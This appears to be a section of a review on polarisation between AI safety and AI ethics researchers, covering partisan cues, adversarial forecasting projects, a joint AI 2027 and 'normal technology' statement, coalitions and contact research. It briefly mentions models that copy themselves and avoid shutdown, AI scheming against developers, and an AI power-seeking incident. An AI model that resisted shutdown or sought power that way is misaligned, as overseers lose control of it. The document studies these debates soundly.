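In 2025, Pew found that Republican voters were not markedly less worried about AI than Democrats. We would expect such a gap if frightening rhetoric, such as the extinction warnings of 2023, had driven Republicans away. Politicians had begun to divide by party earlier, and Republicans' stated objection was to Biden's order on AI, which covered discrimination and workers' rights as well as dangerous models. The association with Biden's administration seems to have mattered more at that stage than the tone of the warnings.

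People can support or oppose a policy simply because they associate it with a party. In a 2003 study, Geoffrey Cohen asked American students to judge either a generous or a strict welfare policy and told some of them which party supported it. The students followed their party's supposed position almost regardless of what the policy contained. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula found that Republican scepticism about climate change tended to grow after Democratic politicians became more prominent in climate news. A measured speech about AI risk by a Democratic senator could therefore divide the parties more than an alarming one by a scientist.

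Rhetoric may have played a larger part in September 2026. Coxon's language was stark, and the attacks followed immediately. But he had named no party, and many of the accusations were about who funded his supporters, most of which had circulated for years. The warning gave the president and his allies an occasion to take a side, but they might also have done so after a calmer warning that reached as many people.

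An experiment could separate the two causes. Researchers could write an alarming and a calm version of the same proposal for compulsory safety tests, then tell participants that Trump supported it, that a Democratic senator did, or nothing about who supported it. If Republicans objected mainly to the Democrat's name, calmer language would win over few of them, and safety advocates would do better to find Republicans willing to publicly support the proposal.

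## What has been proposed to reduce division, and does it work?

Proposals for reducing division range from choosing words more carefully to founding joint institutions, but few have been properly tested among people who work on AI. In the best-documented attempts, opponents came to understand each other and agreed on some policies, but hardly changed their minds about how dangerous AI is. Research on political hostility suggests that brief exercises can make people friendlier towards their opponents, though usually not for long.

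### Better labels and unexpected allies

Bristow and colleagues call the split between safety and ethics a false binary and object to many of the words used to describe it. They argue that "near-term" can imply that researchers who study bias are short-sighted, and that it is inaccurate because bias will persist for the foreseeable future. "Long-term" flatters the people it describes and may be inaccurate too, since uncontrolled AI might do serious harm within ten years. "Ethics" is a poor name for one side because wanting to protect future generations is also an ethical position. Using "safety" to refer only to extinction leaves out harms such as a wrongful arrest caused by faulty software.

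Labels can affect opinion. In a 2011 American survey experiment by Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues, 60% of Republicans agreed that "climate change" was happening, but only 44% agreed when the question used "global warming". Democrats gave the same answer with either term. But the respondents were members of the public answering a quick question. A researcher who has read the other side's papers and found them weak is unlikely to think better of them because of a new label.

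Bristow and colleagues also advise people to act as "surprising validators", saying openly when the other side is right or their own side is wrong. Some safety researchers have already criticised colleagues who dismiss present harms, or urged others to stop quoting their "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the probability of catastrophe that critics on several sides consider unscientific. Such statements also show colleagues who have stayed silent that others share their view.

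Bristow and colleagues did not test this advice, but research on politics gives it some support. In *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2017), Adam Berinsky studied the false rumour that Barack Obama's health law would set up "death panels" to decide which patients deserved care. Corrections worked best when they came from a Republican, who might have been expected to spread the rumour. However, merely repeating the rumour made people more likely to believe it. Bristow and colleagues' paper could have the same effect, because it describes two stereotypes at length before debunking them. They seem to have seen this risk, since they tell readers short of time to skip the stereotypes.

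The only risk in following this advice is losing the goodwill of one's own side, but that loss can be serious. A professor with a permanent job can praise a rival field more safely than a student whose supervisor despises it, so senior people would have to go first.

### Making opponents argue properly

An adversarial collaboration is a joint project in which people who disagree try to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried this with AI risk.

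One attempt to reduce division was a 2022 tournament, described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, debated for four months and had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group moved the other much. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Critics replied that many participants had barely engaged with the arguments, or that the people best able to make the case for concern had not taken part.

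The institute designed a second project to answer these complaints and ran it in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI. The sceptics typically spent 80 hours on the project and the worried group 31. Participants argued on a private forum and met in pairs on video calls every two weeks, where each had to summarise the other's position. Moderators ran most of the calls and intervened on the forum when people became combative.

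| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

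The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the worried group became less worried. The debate may have had little to do with this change. Three of the six members who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because so many leading figures had signed a public statement about the danger. There was no comparison group that skipped the debate, so we can't tell how much of the change would have happened anyway.

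The project improved understanding, or at least showed that the participants already understood each other fairly well. Each group could list most of the other's main arguments, although the sceptics left out the first one on the worried group's own list, that humanity will survive only if many things go right. Seven sceptics and six worried participants said they were satisfied with the other group, and four people were dissatisfied. Misunderstanding therefore seems a poor explanation for such a large disagreement.

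The estimates reflected bigger differences in outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. A forecaster can fully understand both starting points and still find only one convincing.

### What would change their minds?

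The participants also looked for cruxes, questions with answers due by 2030 that would do the most to change their estimates. The arithmetic of belief limits how much any crux can do. Suppose Ruth puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%, and thinks there is a one-in-five chance of a reassuring discovery that would lower her estimate to 6.2%. If the discovery does not come, her estimate should rise to 29.7%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average out at what she believes now:

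0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of seeing evidence that would raise the estimate above 1%. If that chance were higher, the current estimate would already have to be above 0.1%.

The best crux for narrowing the gap was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. AI's short-term economic effects, which people often argue about, were a weak crux.

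The two groups also wanted different evidence. The worried group cared most about progress in making AI systems behave as intended, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. An experiment that reassures one group may therefore not persuade the other. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 was roughly the kind of demonstration the sceptics had asked for, although the METR question set a stricter standard. Asking the same 22 people for new estimates would be an easy way to find out whether such evidence changes their views as they said it would.

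Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether people like themselves had changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the better explanation is that people expect trusted peers to change their minds only for good reasons, though it could also be conformity. Either way, this suggests that surprising validators might be influential, provided they are respected members of the group they are trying to persuade.

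Waiting until 2030 may not settle the argument either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared the 2022 participants' accuracy on questions that have already resolved with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were close to zero, so the participants who have been more accurate so far were not noticeably more or less worried about the long term.

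The project was small, which makes its failure to bring the groups together less conclusive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggests that a project with fewer participants, more time and in-person meetings might make more progress. The choice of participants also matters. Open Philanthropy funded the project, and its staff recommended many of the participants in the worried group. The organisers chose both groups because their estimates were far apart, and people with estimates in the middle might have changed them more.

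### Adversarial collaboration in other sciences

Scientists who have tried adversarial collaboration in other fields mostly liked it. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Tetlock and Clark surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 projects, mostly in psychology and economics. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Often the opponents learned that each theory was right under different conditions. Most said the work was harder than usual but of higher quality, and 27 of the 29 would do it again, although nine of them had reservations.

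These results probably make the method look better than it is. The researchers contacted 87 people, and nobody who had abandoned a project replied. No respondent said the results had favoured their opponent, while five complained that their opponent had not changed enough. Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote this study, also worked on the AI project and has promoted the method for years.

Unlike the AI forecasters, most of these scholars could design an experiment together and look at the result. No such experiment can test predictions of a catastrophe in 2100, but many smaller disputes about AI can be tested this way. Researchers who think AI systems are already scheming against their developers could design a test with those who compare such claims to the old research on ape language. Critics who believe that extinction warnings distract from present harms could help Hoes and Gilardi design the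 next experiment, perhaps on legislators instead of headline readers. If both sides had approved the method beforehand, neither could easily dismiss the result.

*Why They Disagree* divides arguments about AI risk into premises about definitions, facts, causes and morals. These categories offer a way to choose which disputes to test, because experiments can help with disagreements about facts and causes. Disputes about definitions need clearer language, and opponents with different moral priorities may have to accept a compromise.

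### Writing down the common ground

Another approach is to list what opponents already agree on. Two forecasts published in April 2025 came to represent opposite views of AI. In *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others described AI systems that take over AI research and soon far surpass humans. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would change the world gradually, as electricity did.

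That July, people from both sides attended a two-day workshop in Washington and tried to find strong disagreements about the next few years. To their surprise, they failed. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, then drafted a statement that the five forecasters edited until they all accepted it. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* has 11 points of agreement. On policy, the authors all want:

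- frontier companies to have to disclose their safety measures
- independent auditors to test models during training as well as afterwards
- stronger protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models
- governments to employ people who understand AI and to watch for any secret, rapid improvement in it
- AI systems kept away from autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons.

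These are specific enough for a legislator to use, and they weaken the excuse that governments can't act while experts disagree. The failure of the forecasting project also matters less than it seems, because two people can support the same audit even if one thinks the risk is 1% and the other 25%. One of the sceptics in that project argued that both levels of risk were far too high and called for the same response.

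Some of the other points of agreement are less substantial. The authors agree that AI will be a normal technology before "strong AGI" arrives, and that it would not be one if strong AGI arrived in the next decade. They define strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Someone who expects such a system in 2030 and someone who doesn't expect it for generations can both accept that claim. In the statement, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to still outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

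Neither side claims to have resolved the disagreement. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls the main disagreement "paradigmatic" because the *AI 2027* team expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and to overturn calculations based on earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, explains why a middle ground is hard to find and notes that people committed to one worldview have difficulty understanding another.

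The statement shows that the two sides had more in common than their readers assumed, but it is not evidence that the process changed anyone's mind. Nobody seems to have measured whether it changed readers' views of either camp or influenced any law. Its writers had also chosen to talk to each other. Opponents who refuse to meet would be a harder test and probably have less common ground.

### Different fears, the same opponent

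Some people think a coalition doesn't need to agree about AI. They argue that nearly every harm from AI has the same source, a handful of companies that can impose risks on everyone without asking. They say this holds whether the companies' systems are stupid or close to superhuman, because a stupid system is dangerous if someone lets it decide who gets medical care, and a superhuman one is dangerous if nobody can control it. In their view, both problems call for outside scrutiny, legal liability and limits on what companies may build. They conclude that safety and ethics researchers should stop competing for attention and oppose the companies together, along with anyone else who distrusts them.

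Supporters point out that small coalitions have held back other technologies. In 2021, Harvard researchers planned a balloon flight over northern Sweden to test equipment for an experiment on cooling the planet with reflective particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected together with environmental groups, and the Swedish Space Corporation cancelled the flight. The groups did not have to agree on everything. But stopping one university experiment is much easier than restraining companies with billions of dollars in revenue and rivals in China.

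Bristow and colleagues cite some joint efforts on AI, including open letters asking for legal protection for independent testers, restrictions on deepfakes, and coverage of general-purpose AI in the European Union's AI Act. The final Act of 2024 did cover it, which is encouraging, but many other groups had lobbied for the same thing, so the joint effort may not have been decisive. The Senate's 99–1 vote to preserve state AI laws also brought together politicians with very different worries.

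The main objection is that a common opponent can hide real conflicts. Suppose a company lets anyone download a powerful model. An ethics researcher may welcome this because outsiders can inspect the model and small firms can compete. A safety researcher may be alarmed because nobody can recall the model if it proves dangerous. Requiring a licence for large models could please the safety researcher, while the ethics researcher may think it favours large companies. Both want to limit corporate power, but a legislator can't decide from that shared aim whether to require the licence.

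The claim about a single source is also too simple. Police forces, landlords and welfare offices often cause present harms with much older or cheaper software than the frontier companies sell. A ban on training larger models would not help a family wrongly accused of benefit fraud. Bringing the companies under public control would not guarantee safety either, because a democratic government could also lose control of an AI system.

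Critics inside AI safety argue that coalition allies may discourage one another from stating unpopular conclusions. For example, someone might avoid talking about extinction because their partners find it embarrassing. Allies could also learn from one another, and it isn't known which effect is larger. Limiting an alliance to specific issues avoids much of the problem. Two groups can campaign together for whistleblower protection this year and oppose each other on open models next year, as long as neither has promised to agree on everything.

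### A shared conference

One ordinary cause of the divide is that safety and ethics researchers tend to publish and meet in different places. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, led by Stuart Russell, has both camps' terms in its name and holds conferences where researchers from each can learn the other's methods and perhaps start writing papers together. The first was in Paris in February 2025, just before an international AI summit there, and another followed in 2026.

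The association does seem to bring different kinds of researchers together. Bo and colleagues recruited most of the technical, sociotechnical and governance researchers in their survey through the 2026 conference. But a conference with this name attracts people who already like the idea of combining the fields, so the survey can't show that attending changed anyone. Attending the same conference is also only weak evidence of cooperation.

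A better measure would be whether attendees later write more papers across the divide than similar researchers who did not attend. If the conference has more suitable applicants than seats, the organisers could allocate some places by lottery and, two years later, compare the applicants who won places with those who did not. Nobody has yet published such a study.

Bristow and colleagues suggest going further and building institutions in which separate departments handle different risks. Nobody would then have to win an argument about priorities before starting work. The departments would still compete for a budget, though, so a government that set up such an institution might find the same argument continuing inside it.

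### What works on political hostility?

Psychologists have much more evidence about reducing hostility between other groups. The oldest idea is Gordon Allport's argument, from the 1950s, that contact with members of another group reduces prejudice, especially if people have equal status, work towards a common goal and have the support of those in charge. *The contact hypothesis re-evaluated* (2019) reviewed 27 randomised experiments on contact that measured its effects at least a day later. On average, contact reduced prejudice by 0.39 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect, but the reduction was smaller for racial or ethnic prejudice.

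Salma Mousa's football experiment in northern Iraq, published in 2020, is the most useful comparison for a professional community. She randomly assigned Christian players, whom Islamic State had driven from their homes, to all-Christian teams or to teams that included Muslims. Six months after the season ended, players from the mixed teams were more likely to train with Muslims. Outside football, however, they were not clearly more willing to attend a mixed social event or visit a restaurant in Muslim-majority Mosul.

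Another approach is to correct false beliefs about opponents. Douglas Ahler and Gaurav Sood reported in 2018 that Americans thought 38% of Republicans earned over $250,000 a year, when the true figure was about 2%. People also greatly overestimate how many of their political opponents support violence. Joseph Mernyk and colleagues found in 2022 that telling people the real figure reduced their own support for violence, and the effect was still detectable about a month later.

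The largest comparison, *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (2024), by Jan Voelkel and colleagues, tested 25 short online exercises on 32,059 Americans. Most reduced hostility towards supporters of the other party, the best by about ten points on a 100-point scale. One of the most effective was a video of strangers with opposing views building something together and then talking over a beer. Some exercises still had an effect two weeks later, though a smaller one. The exercises that most reduced hostility were generally not the ones that most reduced support for undemocratic practices, so liking opponents more doesn't reliably make people treat them more fairly.

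In *Why depolarization is hard* (2025), Derek Holliday, Yphtach Lelkes and Sean Westwood pooled 77 treatments from 25 studies and found an average improvement of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, which faded within two weeks. Giving people several treatments at once or repeating them didn't help much. They concluded that lasting change would probably have to come from political leaders and institutions.

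### Which results carry over to researchers?

Most of the quick exercises probably don't transfer well to AI safety. Voters in online studies rate millions of strangers they know little about, while a researcher may be rating 50 people whose papers she has read, including one who blocked her grant. A video about friendly strangers won't address her objections to their work. Appeals to a shared national identity are also of little use in an international field and could worsen disputes about China.

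Corrections are more promising where researchers have false beliefs about each other. Safety and ethics papers that discuss both fields seldom reject the other side's risks outright, though people who follow the dispute on social media might expect them to do so constantly. An organiser could ask ethics researchers what they think of extinction risk, ask safety researchers to guess the answers, and then show everyone both sets of answers. This would take an afternoon and might save people years of arguing against views the other side doesn't hold. Accurate guesses would show that misunderstanding wasn't the problem.

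Sustained joint work has the best chance of lasting because it meets most of Allport's conditions. Two researchers who need each other's skills for a paper have a common goal and a reason to keep talking after a workshop ends. The meetings between Chinese and Western AI scientists also suggest that people can cooperate on safety across a much more dangerous divide. But the football study gives reason to expect limited results. A safety researcher may come to trust two colleagues from AI ethics and still have a low opinion of AI ethics as a field.

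Friendly contact between groups can't remove a conflict of interest. Meeting critics won't win over a company that would lose billions by delaying a model. Richard Ngo's advice to do work that outsiders can accept as legitimate may be more useful in such cases, because rivals can judge a group by what it does.

### The case against bridging

Some critics reject bridging the divide on principle. Bristow and colleagues note that some ethics researchers trace the ideas behind AI safety to eugenics and see no value in treating such a movement as a respectable partner. Bristow and colleagues reply using the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept and a conception. The concept of AI safety is broad enough for almost anyone to accept, while a particular conception of it may include objectionable beliefs about humanity's destiny. Someone can reject those beliefs and still want systems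 that people can control. This is a sound argument for studying the problem, but it doesn't oblige anyone to lend their reputation to a particular organisation.

Bridging could also merge lines of research that are useful because they are separate. Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) simulated scientists choosing between two theories. When everyone saw everyone else's results, an unlucky run of early data could make the whole group abandon the better theory. Groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but were right more often. Zollman compares this to research on stomach ulcers. After a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach, most scientists dropped the idea that bacteria caused ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s.

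In later simulations by Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, separation helped only when the problem was hard, for example because the two theories gave very similar results. AI risk may well be hard in this sense. But safety and ethics are already so far apart that a few joint projects would hardly merge them into one field. The "critical bridging" that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour also keeps disagreements explicit.

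Bridging can create false balance too. A panel with one speaker from each camp implies that informed opinion divides about equally, whether or not it does. It also implies that there are only two camps, a complaint that one scholar whom Isch and colleagues studied made about adversarial collaborations. A project meant to overcome a false binary can reinforce it, especially if the organisers choose participants for their opposing views.

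Compromise can also reward stubbornness. Suppose a committee has to state the risk of catastrophe, and its two members say 1% and 25%. If they split the difference, they will report 13%. If the worried member had claimed 61%, they would have reported 31% without any new evidence. Each member therefore gains by taking an extreme position and refusing to move. The forecasting project avoided this by letting people keep their own estimates, and the joint statement listed what still divided its authors. Other efforts to bring the camps together should also record disagreements instead of forcing a compromise.

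Fairness matters as well as accuracy, because if one field has more money and more allies in government, asking both to compromise equally may preserve its advantage. Safety researchers could reasonably start by acknowledging, as some ethics researchers have asked, that talk of extinction benefits AI companies.

### How strong is the evidence?

The table covers evidence of reduced division, so a practice can have a weak rating and still be worth trying.

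| Practice | How it might help | Evidence among people who work on AI | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| More neutral labels | Avoids insulting people before the argument starts | None | Weak; wording affects some survey answers |
| Surprising validators | People trust a speaker who has nothing to gain | None direct; forecasters say they would learn from peers' changes of mind | Moderate for correcting rumours |
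| Adversarial collaboration | Opponents state each other's views and agree on a test | One small project; good mutual understanding, little change in estimates | Moderate for better research, though only from people who finished |
| Joint statements | Show policies that opponents already share | One good example, with no measured effect on readers or laws | Not examined here |
| Issue-by-issue coalitions | People with different fears support the same rule | A few promising cases, with other possible explanations | Weak; similar alliances have stopped small projects |
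| Shared conferences and projects | Regular contact and a common goal | Researchers from several fields attend; no study of later cooperation | Moderate; contact reduces prejudice, but often only in the setting where it happens |
| Correcting false beliefs about opponents | Replaces a caricature with real figures | None | Moderate; one effect lasted about a month |
| Short exercises in goodwill | Make opponents seem likeable | None | Strong for a small immediate effect, weak for a lasting one |
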